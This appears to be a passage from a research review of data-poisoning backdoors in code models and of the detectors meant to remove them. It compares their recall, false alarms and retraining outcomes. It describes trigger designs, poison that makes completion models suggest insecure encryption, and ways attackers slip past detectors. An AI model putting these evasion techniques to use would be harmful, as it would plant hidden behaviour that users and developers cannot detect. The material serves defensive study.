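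On seq2seq, the encoder output worked very well in six of the eight Java settings. It did even better in Python, where recall was at least 99.8% and attack success fell to 0 in all eight settings, including those with dynamic backdoors that had seldom succeeded in the first place. In the image experiments, recall was lowest where the backdoor was weakest, so the high recall on these backdoors is further reason to think that the models had learned the trigger better than their attack success rates suggest.

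The worst seq2seq result with the encoder output came from the static grammar trigger at a 1% poisoning rate in Java. The defender deleted about 7,400 methods, of which only about 190 were poisoned, and the attack worked as well as before. The model had learned this backdoor, which succeeded 97.2% of the time with no defence, so the scarcity of poisoned samples is a more likely cause than a failure to learn it. At 5%, the test caught 99.9% of the same kind of sample. For a gap of the same size, poison at 1% contributes only about a fifth as much variance as poison at 5%. But scarcity cannot be the only cause, because the test caught 99.8% of the grammar-trigger poison at 1% in Python. The Java methods came from only nine projects, and differences between those projects' coding habits may have taken up the top ten directions.

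Neither representation was always better on seq2seq. With dynamic targets at 5% in Java, context vectors caught 99.8% of the fixed-trigger poison but only 6.7% of the grammar-trigger poison, while the encoder output caught 48.2% and 98.6%. A defender who does not know the form of the attack has no obvious way to choose between them. Deleting the methods that score highest under either representation would guard against both failures, but could remove up to twice as many methods.

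### Why the encoder output failed on code2seq

On code2seq, the encoder output was almost useless for detecting poison. Recall in Java never exceeded 31.9%, and cleaning did not reduce attack success by more than 1.4 percentage points in any setting. In two of the four settings at 5%, the test caught less poison than random deletion would have.

The cause appears to be how code2seq combines its paths. Its encoder output is the average of a method's n path vectors, so every path has the same weight, 1/n. If 10 of a method's 200 paths run through the trigger, they make up only 5% of the average. The decoder starts from this average but then attends to individual paths, and a model that has learned the backdoor can put most of its attention weight on those ten. The trigger then stands out in the context vectors even though the encoder output barely changes.

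In Java, context vectors caught 93.0% to 97.7% of the poison at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%. At 1%, they caught 64.5% with the fixed trigger and 34.2% with the grammar trigger, and both attacks still succeeded about 90% of the time after retraining. In Python, they caught at least 83.8% in every setting, and attack success never exceeded 0.24% after retraining. However, code2seq performed poorly on Python, with an F1 score of 18.1 on clean data compared with 26.7 for seq2seq.

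### What deletion cost in clean code

The defender deletes one and a half times as many samples as the attacker planted, so at least a third of the deleted methods are clean. In Java, that is at least 12,900 clean methods (2.6% of the clean data) at a poisoning rate of 5%, and at least 27,200 (5.6%) at a rate of 10%.

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi conclude that cleaning did not harm performance on ordinary code. The Java results support this, since every retrained model scored within 1.3 points of one trained on clean data. In Python, however, seq2seq's F1 score after cleaning at a rate of 10% was between 23.4 and 24.9, compared with 26.7 for a model trained on clean data. Losing 5.6% of the training methods at random would be unlikely to lower the score that much. The deleted methods may have been unusually informative, since an outlier test tends to flag unusual code. Some of the difference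 could also be chance, because the researchers report only one figure per setting.

### Backdoors that survived high recall

In several settings the test removed nearly all the poison, yet the retrained model still had the backdoor. The clearest case is code2seq with a static target and the grammar trigger at 5% poisoning. Recall was 96.0%, so about 1,000 of the roughly 25,800 poisoned methods stayed in the training data. They made up only 0.2% of what remained, but the attack still succeeded 31.6% of the time after retraining.

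The next table compares this case with others in Java. The number of poisoned examples left after cleaning follows from the recall and the size of the training set.

| Model and backdoor (all scored with context vectors) | Recall | Poisoned methods left | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code2seq, static, grammar, 5% | 96.0% | about 1,030 | 96.9% | 31.6% |
| Code2seq, static, fixed, 5% | 96.9% | about 800 | 97.4% | 2.2% |
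| Code2seq, dynamic, fixed, 10% | 97.7% | about 1,250 | 65.8% | 20.3% |
| Code2seq, dynamic, grammar, 10% | 97.6% | about 1,310 | 59.0% | 0.1% |
| Seq2seq, dynamic, grammar, 10% | 93.7% | about 3,430 | 67.9% | 16.0% |

The number of poisoned methods left behind is a poor predictor of whether the backdoor survives. The two dynamic attacks on code2seq at 10% left almost the same number, but one still succeeded a fifth of the time and the other almost never did. The grammar trigger survived better than the fixed trigger when the target was static, but worse when it was dynamic.

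Chance may account for part of this, since a model trained on a few hundred remaining examples could learn the backdoor in one run and not in another. The remaining examples are also the ones whose vectors in the first model were most like those of clean code, so the second model may learn more or less about the trigger from them than it would from typical poisoned methods. In Python, with the static grammar trigger at a 1% poisoning rate, cleaning left about 670 of the 4,100 poisoned methods in code2seq's training set. Recall was 83.8%, well below that of any attack in the table, but attack success fell from 78.0% to 0.04%.

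## Code completion and code search: the cost of false alarms

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi deleted a fixed multiple of the true amount of poison, which limited how much clean code they could lose. A detector that flags everything above a threshold, or a whole cluster, has no such limit. In experiments on code completion and code search, such detectors often discarded a third or more of the clean data, and sometimes most of it.

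### Weak encryption settings in two completion models

In *You Autocomplete Me* (2020), Schuster, Song and colleagues poisoned two models that complete Python code as a programmer types. One was based on GPT-2, a transformer with over 100 million parameters. The other, Pythia, is a recurrent network that reads a program's syntax tree and predicts only attributes, the names that follow a dot, such as `listdir` in `os.listdir`. Both were trained on 2,800 popular GitHub repositories.

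Training on the poisoned data made the models suggest insecure settings. These included ECB, an encryption mode that reveals patterns because it encrypts identical blocks of text identically, and SSLv3, an outdated protocol for secure connections. The untargeted attack promotes the insecure setting wherever a programmer has to choose one, so it is a form of triggerless poisoning. The targeted attack promotes it only in files from a particular repository or developer, which the model recognises by a feature such as a standard comment at the top. That comment works as a trigger, but the victim's files already contain it, so the attacker does not need to modify them.

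After untargeted poisoning, ECB was GPT-2's top suggestion in 100% of test files, up from 0%, and SSLv3 in 90.5%, up from 2.2%. Pythia was harder to poison. SSLv3 became its top suggestion 39.5% of the time, and ECB never did. Accuracy on other completions hardly changed in either model.

Schuster and colleagues then tried to find the poisoned files with activation clustering and spectral signatures. They gave the defender files from the attacker's own poisoning set, which no real defender would have, to help decide which cluster or which scores counted as poisoned. Each cell in the table gives recall first and the false positive rate second.

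| Model | Attack | Setting promoted | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Untargeted | ECB | 86.0% / 81.0% | 80.0% / 83.2% |
| GPT-2 | Untargeted | SSLv3 | 75.0% / 45.0% | 43.0% / 48.8% |
| GPT-2 | Targeted | ECB | 92.3% / 41.2% | 82.7% / 89.8% |
| GPT-2 | Targeted | SSLv3 | 73.0% / 42.9% | 57.0% / 57.2% |
| Pythia | Untargeted | ECB | 100.0% / 87.5% | 39.0% / 54.8% |
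| Pythia | Untargeted | SSLv3 | 100.0% / 33.6% | 98.0% / 20.5% |
| Pythia | Targeted | ECB | 100.0% / 54.9% | 42.3% / 50.1% |
| Pythia | Targeted | SSLv3 | 99.7% / 44.5% | 100.0% / 17.8% |

Schuster and colleagues do not define their false positive rate. Their conclusion that either defence would remove a substantial part of the legitimate corpus is consistent with the usual definition, the share of clean files wrongly flagged as poisoned. They also do not report how many clean and poisoned files they tested, so the detectors' precision is unknown.

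A detector that flagged files at random would have a recall equal to its false positive rate. Spectral signatures did worse than chance in six of the eight settings, flagging a smaller share of the poisoned files than of the clean ones. Activation clustering always beat chance, but by only five percentage points for the untargeted ECB attack on GPT-2.

Even the best result would discard many clean files. In a corpus of 100,000 clean files and 800 poisoned ones, with a recall of 100% and a false positive rate of 17.8%, the defender would delete 17,800 clean files along with the 800 poisoned ones, a precision of 4.3%.

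Pythia fits the earlier pattern of low recall where the backdoor is weak, since spectral signatures found the SSLv3 poison but not the ECB poison, which Pythia barely learned. GPT-2 is an exception, because it learned the untargeted ECB attack completely and spectral signatures still failed. The contents of the poisoned files may explain these results better. They were ordinary corpus files with a few lines added, so a vector representing a whole file mostly reflects the original code.

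Schuster and colleagues did not retrain the models on the cleaned data, so these tests do not show whether the attacks would have survived. The only repair they tested was fine-pruning, which alters the trained model instead of the dataset.

### Screening by size, similarity and popularity

Simpler screens need no trained model, but they also flag too much clean code. The 800 or more files that the attack adds contain about 180,000 lines of code on average. A single repository containing all of them would look suspicious, because only 1.5% of repositories have more or bigger files. However, repositories of over 180,000 lines supply about 42% of the code in the training corpus. A defender who dropped them would lose all of that code and still miss an attacker who spread the files across several smaller repositories.

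Schuster and colleagues also tested whether the poisoned files in a targeted attack resemble the target's code. They used MOSS, a program that measures software similarity, to compare each of five poisoning sets with the target's files. It matched 42 lines on average, compared with 46 for the same number of random files from the corpus. This is unsurprising because the poisoned files come from other projects and borrow only a short identifying feature from the target. Schuster and colleagues expect a search for that feature to work, but the defender would have to run a separate search for every repository or developer that an attacker might choose.

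Popularity is another possible screen, but stars are easy to fake, and deleting code from repositories with few stars can make the model worse. *SantaCoder* (2023) compared models trained on different selections of public code, using programming problems that come with tests. With no additional filter, the model solved 35% of the Java problems, 33% of the JavaScript ones and 36% of the Python ones in at least one of 100 attempts. When the training data included only code from repositories with enough stars, these figures fell to 30%, 30% and 31%.

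*OpenCoder* (2024) reports a similar result for two models with 1.5 billion parameters. The model trained only on code from repositories with at least five stars did worse than the one trained on the original data. OpenCoder's developers think the filtered code was better on average but less varied.

Deleting code does not always make a model worse. When SantaCoder's developers removed more near-copies, the model solved 38% of the Java problems and 37% of the JavaScript ones. The harm from a false alarm therefore depends on whether the deleted file contains something the remaining files lack. Outlier tests are a particular concern because they tend to flag unusual code.

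### Owners who poison their own code

*CoProtector* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2022) proposed poisoning as protection for programmers who do not want companies to train models on their code. The tool, also called CoProtector, adds poisoned functions to a repository along with a notice that warns crawlers to stay away, so it harms only the models of developers who ignore the notice. The organisers of Poison Fountain, by contrast, openly want to damage AI systems, according to *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026).

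CoProtector's untargeted poison lowers a model's general performance. In the detection tests, this poison consisted of functions with random words in place of their names and other identifiers. The targeted poison is a watermark backdoor that lets the owner later test whether a model learned from the repository. Mixed poison both lowers performance and adds the watermark.

Sun, Du and colleagues tested the two outlier detectors on DeepCS, a neural search model that compares the vector for a query with the vectors for functions. They trained it from scratch on 394,471 Java functions with comments and measured its mean reciprocal rank, or MRR. MRR is the average of a score given to each query, which is 1 if the right function comes first in the results, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. DeepCS scored 0.378 without poison.

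Two of their measures differ from the usual ones. Their poison proportion is relative to the clean data, so 100% means one poisoned function for every clean one, a poisoning rate of 50%. Their false positive rate is the share of deleted samples that were clean, or one minus the precision. The next table converts their results at a proportion of 100% to the usual false positive rate.

| Detector | Poison | Recall | Clean share of deletions | False positive rate, usual sense |
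|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | Targeted | 37.1% | 33.0% | 18.3% |
| Activation clustering | Untargeted | 45.4% | 49.2% | 44.0% |
| Activation clustering | Mixed | 48.6% | 45.4% | 40.4% |
| Spectral signatures | Targeted | 76.7% | 48.9% | 73.4% |
| Spectral signatures | Untargeted | 78.9% | 47.4% | 71.1% |
| Spectral signatures | Mixed | 77.7% | 48.2% | 72.3% |

Spectral signatures achieved respectable recall largely by deleting so much data. Removing one and a half times the amount of poison meant deleting three quarters of the dataset, and deleting that much at random would have caught 75% of the poison. Activation clustering was also close to chance on the untargeted poison. It did better on the watermarks but missed nearly two thirds of them.

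The best result came at a proportion of 50%, where spectral signatures caught 94.5% of the targeted poison but also deleted about 109,000 (28%) of the clean functions. At proportions below 1%, more than 89% of the functions that either detector deleted were clean. Activation clustering deleted 194,065 functions (49.2%) from a dataset with no poison.

### How much of the damage came from the deletions

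Sun, Du and colleagues then retrained DeepCS on the data that the detectors had not removed. The table shows how much MRR fell compared with a model trained on the original clean data.

| Untargeted poison added | Poisoning rate | After activation clustering | After spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 30.2% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 34.9% | 8.2% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 24.3% | 17.5% |
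| 100% | 50.0% | 47.4% | 46.3% |

With no filtering, the same kind of poison lowered MRR by 7.3% at a proportion of 10% and by 23.4% at 100%. So at 10%, cleaning with activation clustering lowered MRR far more than the poison did, while cleaning with spectral signatures made almost no difference.

Poison cannot account for the 30.2% drop in the first row. Only about 394 of the functions were poisoned, and poisoning a hundred times as many caused a drop of just 7.3%. If activation clustering deleted as much data here as it did from the unpoisoned dataset, the model lost about half its training data. But the drop was only 4.8% at a poisoning proportion of 1%, so the damage must have depended heavily on how the clustering happened to split the data, or on chance differences between training runs. Sun, Du and colleagues give one figure per setting and do not report how much data each run deleted.

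The last row is a better comparison because activation clustering barely changed the mix of clean and poisoned code. It removed 45.4% of the poison and 44.0% of the clean functions, which nearly halved the dataset but left the poisoning rate at about 49%. The MRR loss doubled, from 23.4% to 47.4%, and most of the additional loss probably came from having less clean data. Spectral signatures lowered the poisoning rate only to 42% and left just 114,000 clean functions. Confirming that the lost clean data was responsible would have required retraining on the original data after deleting the same number of clean functions at random.

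A model already trained on other code may lose much less. *DeCoMa* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests a detector of the same name on CoProtector's watermarks and others, using CodeT5, a model pretrained on code. The detector looks for pairs of features that occur together unusually often, such as an odd variable name in the code and an odd word in its comment. It ignores pairs that are also common in a small clean dataset and deletes every sample that contains any of the remaining pairs.

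DeCoMa caught all the watermarked samples in the main tests, with a false positive rate of about 37%. It also flagged 34% to 43% of the samples in unwatermarked datasets. CodeT5 still performed nearly as well after fine-tuning on the remaining data as after fine-tuning on clean data. Fine-tuning a pretrained model needs less data than training DeepCS from scratch, which could explain the difference between the two models, though DeCoMa may also have deleted less valuable code.

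In the same study, the older detectors again did poorly on CoProtector's watermarks. For code search, activation clustering caught 47% of them at a false positive rate of 36–37%, and spectral signatures caught 26–31% at 12%. For code summarisation, neither did better than random deletion. Xiao, Chen and colleagues also checked whether retrained models still had one of the watermarks, at five poisoning rates on each of three tasks. The watermark was still detectable in 14 of the 15 cases after activation clustering. DeCoMa deleted the entire dataset in three cases, because every sample carried the watermark, and the watermark was gone in the other 12.

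Malicious backdoors in code search models were no easier for the older detectors to find. *Backdooring Neural Code Search* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2023) planted triggers in function and variable names. Activation clustering caught fewer than 35% of the poisoned samples while flagging more than 10% of the clean ones, and spectral signatures caught fewer than 10% of the poisoned samples. Against *BadCS* (2023), another code search attack, spectral signatures caught at most 28.85%.

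### Poison that compiles and passes tests

According to *Train in Vain* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), CoProtector has two weaknesses as a deterrent. Almost none of the functions it alters still compile, so a compiler check would expose them. It also has little effect on a pretrained model unless nearly all the fine-tuning data is poisoned. The paper proposes another method, FunPoison, which inserts short statements that run without changing what a function does. Apache Commons Lang, a widely used Java library, still passed all 57,764 of its tests after FunPoison was applied to a tenth of its functions.

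DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, a small code model, solved 31% of test problems on its first attempt before fine-tuning and 38% after fine-tuning on 100,000 clean Java functions. When 10% of those functions were poisoned, it solved only 20%. The model had learned to add statements like the poisoned ones to its own programs, where they usually accompanied errors. When the researchers placed the same statements in branches that never run, poisoning 10% of the functions did no harm.

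Xiao, Wang and colleagues tested FunPoison against the two outlier tests, against DeCoMa, and against KillBadCode, which is a naturalness test. Their false positive rate is the usual one, the share of clean samples wrongly flagged as poisoned.

| Detector | Recall at 10% | False positives at 10% | Poisoning rate after cleaning | Recall at 50% | False positives at 50% | Poisoning rate after cleaning |
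|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 17% | 6% | 8.9% | 9% | 6% | 49.2% |
| Activation clustering | 72% | 42% | 5.1% | 15% | 65% | 70.8% |
| KillBadCode | 41% | 24% | 7.9% | 40% | 21% | 43.2% |
| DeCoMa | 54% | 43% | 8.2% | 83% | 44% | 23.3% |

Activation clustering did best at a 10% poisoning rate, which it halved. At 50%, it deleted mostly clean code and raised the rate to 70.8%. DeCoMa had caught every watermark in its own main tests, but it missed almost half of the FunPoison samples at 10%. FunPoison draws on many different statements, so it does not leave the frequently repeated pairs that DeCoMa looks for.

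Models fine-tuned on the 10% datasets after cleaning with KillBadCode or DeCoMa still did worse than the original DeepSeek-Coder. The surviving poison is a more likely cause than the loss of clean data, which should reduce what a model gains from fine-tuning but would not normally make it worse than it was before.

Static analysis did not help either. Xiao, Wang and colleagues ran 33 rules from CodeQL, a tool that searches code for known kinds of fault, and got the same alerts on clean and poisoned programs. They also trained a classifier on labelled examples, half of them poisoned. It flagged every clean sample and was right only 10.39% of the time. This result is hard to interpret. If half the test samples were also poisoned, a defender could reverse every classification and be right almost 90% of the time. If the classifier flagged every sample, only about a tenth of the test samples were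 poisoned, which does not match the stated set-up.

Having a language model rewrite each function instead of deleting it would avoid losing clean code. GPT-4 removed the poison from 6% of 500 samples and CodeLlama-7B-Instruct from 7%. Both models date from 2023, and current ones might do considerably better.

FunPoison's developers tested it only on Java and only with fine-tuning, and they leave open whether it would affect a model pretrained from scratch. Four of them also worked on *DuCodeMark* (2026), which pairs a watermark with poison that can be suppressed.

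## Looking for unnatural tokens instead of unusual vectors

A few planted tokens can get lost in a vector that represents a whole function, so token tests look for the tokens themselves.

### ONION: from sentences to functions

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, designed a test of this kind for ordinary prose. It uses perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. A perplexity of 50 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 50 equally likely words each time. ONION deletes each word of a sentence in turn and computes

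fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

where p₀ is the perplexity of the full sentence and pᵢ the perplexity without word i. If fᵢ is large, the sentence becomes much easier to predict once the word is gone, and ONION removes the word.

In one film review, the trigger "mn" appeared in the middle of the phrase "will leave frowns on more than a few faces". ONION removed "mn", along with the harmless word "screen". It often removed harmless words, but across all the tests, accuracy on clean text fell by only about one percentage point on average, while attack success fell by 56.

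Qi and colleagues intended ONION mainly for screening inputs to a trained model. When they used it to remove words from training data instead, it cut the success rate of a rare-word trigger on the language model BERT by 87 points. It cut the success rate of a whole-sentence trigger by only 3 points, because it left some of the sentence behind and BERT learned the backdoor from the remaining words. Triggers without odd words are even harder for ONION to catch. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), a backdoor triggered by an emotional writing style still worked at least 98% of the time after ONION had screened the inputs.

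Using ONION on source code requires a language model trained on code. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) replaced the original GPT-2 with CodeGPT, which has the same architecture. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models*, did the same and tested ONION on datasets with 2% poison. Its precision was between 0.4% and 2.8%, depending on the attack, compared with 2% for flagging samples at random.

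*Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a C function containing a planted `if` statement whose body never runs. Deleting the ordinary tokens `static` and `uint8_t` made the function more predictable, but deleting any single token of this trigger made it less predictable. The tokens in a statement help predict one another, so removing one, such as a bracket, makes the `if` statement look more unusual.

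### CodeDetector: tokens that damage a trained model

Li and colleagues proposed a different test, CodeDetector, which measures a token's effect on a model trained on the suspect data:

1. Train a model on the whole dataset.
2. Use integrated gradients to score how much each token contributes to the model's prediction. This technique changes the input gradually from a blank one to the real one and adds up how strongly the output responds to each token along the way. Keep the tokens with a normalised score above 0.5.
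3. Insert each of these tokens into every sample of a test set and measure the model's performance again.
4. If performance falls by at least 30% of its original value (a threshold of 0.3), treat the token as a trigger and delete every training sample that contains it.

In Li and colleagues' own tests, CodeDetector found every poisoned sample from three attacks that used fixed triggers: renamed identifiers, constants rewritten as sums, and dead code. Precision ranged from 73.5% to 89.4%. These triggers included distinctive tokens, such as `testo` in an invented variable name, and one such token is enough to find every sample with that trigger. In a fourth attack, CodeGPT wrote a different statement for each sample, and recall fell to 40.8% and precision to 37.7%.

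CodeDetector tests tokens one at a time, so it can miss a trigger whose tokens are ordinary and work only in combination. Sun and colleagues trained CodeBERT on clone detection, the task of deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing. Their trigger was a dead `if` statement that compared a sine with −28. Inserting the whole statement reduced the model's F1 score from 98.22% to zero. When they inserted its tokens separately, the most harmful one, `sin`, lowered F1 only to 97.19%, a drop of about 0.01, which is far below the threshold of 0.3.

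Sun and colleagues could not obtain CodeDetector's original code, so they also rebuilt it from its published description, and its recall was close to zero in all their tests. This conflicts with Li and colleagues' results on renamed identifiers. Multi-token triggers do not explain the conflict, because some of the tests used single-token triggers. The figures in the journal version, by Yuan and colleagues, are also suspect, because CodeDetector and the team's own detector have exactly the same range of false positive rates for code search, 1.11% to 20.31%. The results from the rebuilt version are therefore weak evidence about how well CodeDetector works.

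### KillBadCode: adding up small clues across a dataset

KillBadCode, Sun and colleagues' own detector, deletes tokens one at a time, as ONION does, but evaluates each token over the whole dataset. It relies on the observation, known as the naturalness of code, that programmers write code so repetitive and predictable that even a simple statistical model can learn it.

The model here is a 4-gram model, which predicts each token from the three before it by counting how often such sequences occurred in its training data. It measures predictability by cross-entropy, the average number of bits needed to encode each token:

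H = −(1/n) Σ log₂ P(xᵢ | xᵢ₋₃, xᵢ₋₂, xᵢ₋₁)

A token with a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 costs 10. Perplexity is 2 to the power H. KillBadCode works as follows:

1. Train the 4-gram model on a small amount of clean code.
2. Compute the cross-entropy of every function in the suspect dataset.
3. Delete each token in turn and compute the cross-entropy again. If it falls, record the size of the fall. If it rises, ignore the token in that function.
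4. Add up the recorded falls for each distinct token across the dataset.
5. Treat the ten tokens with the largest totals as triggers, and delete every sample that contains any of them.

KillBadCode deletes the whole sample because removing only the trigger would leave the attacker's wrong answer in the training data.

This example uses invented probabilities. An attacker has changed `return total;` to `return total_rb;`, and the tokenizer (the program that divides code into tokens) splits the new name into `total` and `_rb`.

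| Version | Bits for each token | Cross-entropy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return`, `total`, `_rb`, `;` | 2, 3, 10, 5 | 5.0 | |
| Without `_rb` | 2, 3, 1 | 2.0 | falls by 3.0 |
| Without `total` | 2, 10, 5 | 5.7 | rises by 0.7 |

The clean training code never contained `_rb`, so `_rb` has a surprisal of 10 bits and makes the semicolon after it harder to predict. Deleting it lowers the average surprisal by 3 bits per token.

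Now suppose that 200 of 20,000 functions contain this trigger. Deleting `_rb` saves 3 bits in each, or 600 bits in total. Deleting a rare but innocent name might save 4 bits each time, but if the name appears in only 30 functions, its total is 120. ONION would score the innocent name as more suspicious, while KillBadCode would rank the trigger higher. Sun and colleagues saw this pattern with real tokens. Deleting `hex` changed the score of one function more than deleting the trigger `rb` did, but `rb` had the larger total.

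Adding up the falls also favours common tokens. A name with a fall of only 0.2 bits in each of 5,000 functions totals 1,000 bits, more than the trigger. KillBadCode always selects ten tokens, even if the dataset contains no poison. If an attack uses a single trigger token, the other nine on the list are harmless, and the number of clean functions KillBadCode deletes depends mainly on how common those nine are.

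### Results in 20 scenarios

Sun and colleagues tested KillBadCode on four tasks, each with 1% of the training samples poisoned: defect detection in C (21,854 samples), clone detection in Java (90,102), code search in Python (251,820) and code repair in Java (46,680). They used five attacks on each task. Two add a token such as `rb` to names; one always uses the same token, and the other uses one of five. Another two insert Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi's dead code, which is fixed in one attack and generated from a grammar in the other. The fifth renames variables.

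The next table gives the average over the five attacks, with recall first and the false positive rate second.

| Task | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | ONION | KillBadCode | KillBadCode's run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 27% / 26% | 26% / 13% | 25% / 69% | 100% / 10% | 20 minutes |
| Clone detection | 23% / 34% | 1% / 3% | 26% / 63% | 100% / 9% | 21 minutes |
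| Code search | 17% / 27% | 7% / 9% | 43% / 80% | 100% / 6% | 43 minutes |
| Code repair | 55% / 31% | 1% / 3% | 32% / 74% | 100% / 2% | 5 minutes |

KillBadCode did far better than the three detectors in the table and the fourth baseline, a rebuilt CodeDetector. It was also faster, because training the 4-gram model takes seconds. ONION needed between 17 and 43 hours per task, and on code repair the two representation tests took almost 25 hours, nearly all of it to train the poisoned model. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ONION, because Sun and colleagues counted any fall in perplexity as suspicious, while Qi and colleagues tune the threshold. But Li and colleagues did tune the threshold for code, and their results were no better than chance.

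The study's reported average false positive rate is 8.30%, but the 20 published figures average 6.8%. Those figures range from 0.5% to 23.4%, and the attack that renames variables caused the highest rate on every task. On code search, that attack led KillBadCode to delete about 50,600 clean functions along with some 2,500 poisoned ones.

The published precision figures, mostly above 90%, do not fit a poisoning rate of 1%. For example, the study reports a precision of 96.4% for the fixed `rb` trigger on defect detection. But at a recall of 100% and a false positive rate of 3.81%, KillBadCode would delete about 219 poisoned functions and 824 clean ones, which is a precision of 21%. The published figure would be about right if half the samples were poisoned.

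### What KillBadCode needs to work

A larger language model makes the detector worse. Sun and colleagues repeated the fixed `rb` test on defect detection with two transformers in place of the 4-gram model.

| Language model | Recall | False positive rate | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-gram model | 100% | 3.8% | 20 minutes |
| CodeBERT | 59.9% | 65.2% | 6 hours 33 minutes |
| CodeLlama | 100% | 92.9% | 21 hours 18 minutes |

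They attribute this to how much context each model uses. A transformer can use the whole function to predict the next token, so one odd token hardly affects its predictions. The 4-gram model uses only the previous three tokens, so an unfamiliar one disrupts every prediction that depends on it.

The choice of tokenizer matters even more. KillBadCode uses CodeLlama's tokenizer, and replacing it with CodeBERT's reduced recall on defect detection from 100% to 8.4% and raised the false positive rate to 14.5%. Sun and colleagues explain that CodeBERT's tokenizer splits code into larger pieces, which can hide a trigger inside a longer token. That explanation fits a suffix such as `_rb`, but recall also fell sharply for dead-code triggers made of several separate words.

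The 4-gram model needs only about 2,000 functions, which can come from a different source than the suspect data but must be clean. When Yuan and colleagues poisoned 0.5% of this reference code, recall on code repair fell from 100% to 0.11%. At that rate, ten poisoned functions in 2,000 would be enough to defeat the detector, presumably because the trigger is no longer unfamiliar to a 4-gram model trained on it.

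Yuan and colleagues recommend taking the reference code from well-known benchmarks and checking it by hand. They also suggest training several 4-gram models on different parts of that code and comparing the tokens the models flag. But benchmark code is not guaranteed to be clean. Li and colleagues list poisoned copies of benchmarks among the ways an attacker could reach developers.

### Two filters to save clean code

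DetBadCode, Yuan and colleagues' extension of KillBadCode, adds two checks before deleting anything.

The label filter compares how often each flagged token occurs under different labels. An attacker who wants defective code to pass as safe puts the trigger in samples labelled "safe", so the trigger should be much more common there. For a token t, the filter computes

log(P(t | 0) / P(t | 1))

where 0 and 1 are the two labels. If `rb` appears in 200 safe functions and 5 defective ones, and the two groups are the same size, the ratio is 40 and its natural logarithm about 3.7. A name that appears equally often in both groups scores zero. The filter combines this score with a measure of how far the two distributions differ overall, and drops tokens whose imbalance could easily be due to chance.

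DetBadCode then uses program analysis to check each sample that contains a remaining token. It checks whether the code would still compile without the token, and compares CodeBERT vectors to see whether the name would keep its meaning. For example, `get_credential_rb` means much the same without `rb`, so the token appears to have been added and DetBadCode deletes the sample. It keeps a sample if the code needs every flagged token in it.

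Yuan and colleagues tested DetBadCode on the three attacks that had caused the most false positives. Recall stayed at 100% in all 12 cases, and the average false positive rate fell from 9.8% to 5.3%. The rate fell most for grammar triggers in defect detection, from 14.9% to 2.0%. Renamed variables remained difficult, with false positive rates of 11% to 14% on every task except code repair. The 8.30% in the journal paper's abstract is the earlier KillBadCode average, not a result for DetBadCode.

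Ablations that removed one filter at a time suggest that the label filter accounts for most of the drop in false positives. On clone detection, the false positive rate was 13.3% with neither filter, 12.5% with only program analysis, 7.1% with only the label filter, and 6.4% with both. The benefit was smaller on code search and code repair, whose samples have no fixed labels to compare. Together, the filters added 3 to 12 minutes to the run time.

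### What retraining showed

Sun and colleagues also fine-tuned CodeBERT on the data that KillBadCode had cleaned. Each cell in the table gives results for models trained on clean, poisoned and cleaned data, in that order, averaged over the five attacks.

| Task | Attack success | Ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 30.8% / 99.2% / 33.5% | accuracy 63.5% / 61.9% / 61.7% |
| Clone detection | 1.6% / 100% / 4.0% | F1 98.7% / 98.2% / 97.9% |
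| Code repair | 0% / 100% / 3.8% | BLEU 78.4 / 77.6 / 77.4 |

Attack success on defect detection is high even for a clean model because the model misses many defects anyway. On code search, the attack raised the planted code to the top 5% of results on average. After cleaning, it ranked around the middle, about where a clean model ranks it. The deletions barely reduced ordinary performance on any task, possibly because CodeBERT is pretrained.

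In the code repair test with five trigger tokens, the model retrained on data cleaned by KillBadCode still wrote the attacker's program 15.2% of the time, while a model trained on unpoisoned data never did. This is hard to reconcile with the reported recall. If KillBadCode had caught all the poisoned samples, the retrained model would have had no examples of that program to learn from. Either some poisoned samples survived or the attack success figure is wrong.

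### Triggers that do not repeat

KillBadCode outperforms ONION because it adds up evidence across samples, which works only if the attacker reuses the same tokens. All five attacks in the main tests do so. Even the trigger statements generated from a grammar draw on a small vocabulary, and one recurring token is enough to find them all. The 20 scenarios did not include adaptive triggers, which depend on the surrounding program, or triggerless poison.

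Yuan and colleagues tested DetBadCode on Li and colleagues' attack in which a language model writes a different statement for each sample. On defect detection, it caught 94.2% of the poisoned samples, with a false positive rate of 23.5%. Recall was probably this high because the statements were less varied than they seem. Among the tokens that CodeDetector flagged in such samples, Li and colleagues found words that the language model used often. Yuan and colleagues do not appear to have retrained a model after cleaning this dataset, so the effect of the remaining poisoned samples is unknown.

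Two other tests gave the attacker some knowledge of the detector. In the first, the attacker used CodeBERT to blend the trigger `rb` with a word that suited the context. In the second, the attacker chose the least surprising combination of one of five trigger tokens and a variable name. Average recall was 96.5% in the first test and 94.9% in the second. The second attack still uses only five trigger tokens, so their totals can build up.

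An attacker could also use a very common word. Sun and colleagues tried `get`, which appears in 61% of the Python functions in the code search dataset. The planted code ranked in the middle of the search results, because `get` occurs in too many unrelated functions for the model to associate it with the attacker's target.

FunPoison's varied statements are a harder case, which may be why KillBadCode missed more than half of them.

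A low poisoning rate could cause similar trouble, even with a fixed trigger. Sun and colleagues found 100% recall at every rate they tested, from 1% to 50%, but Gao and colleagues' attacks used about 0.025%. At that rate, only five of the 20,000 functions in the earlier example would contain `_rb`. The trigger's total would fall from 600 bits to 15, below the innocent name's 120.

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that DetBadCode may also miss backdoors triggered by coding style or by systematic restructuring of the program, because such triggers add no distinctive token. It does not examine comments either, although they are half of each training pair in code search and summarisation.

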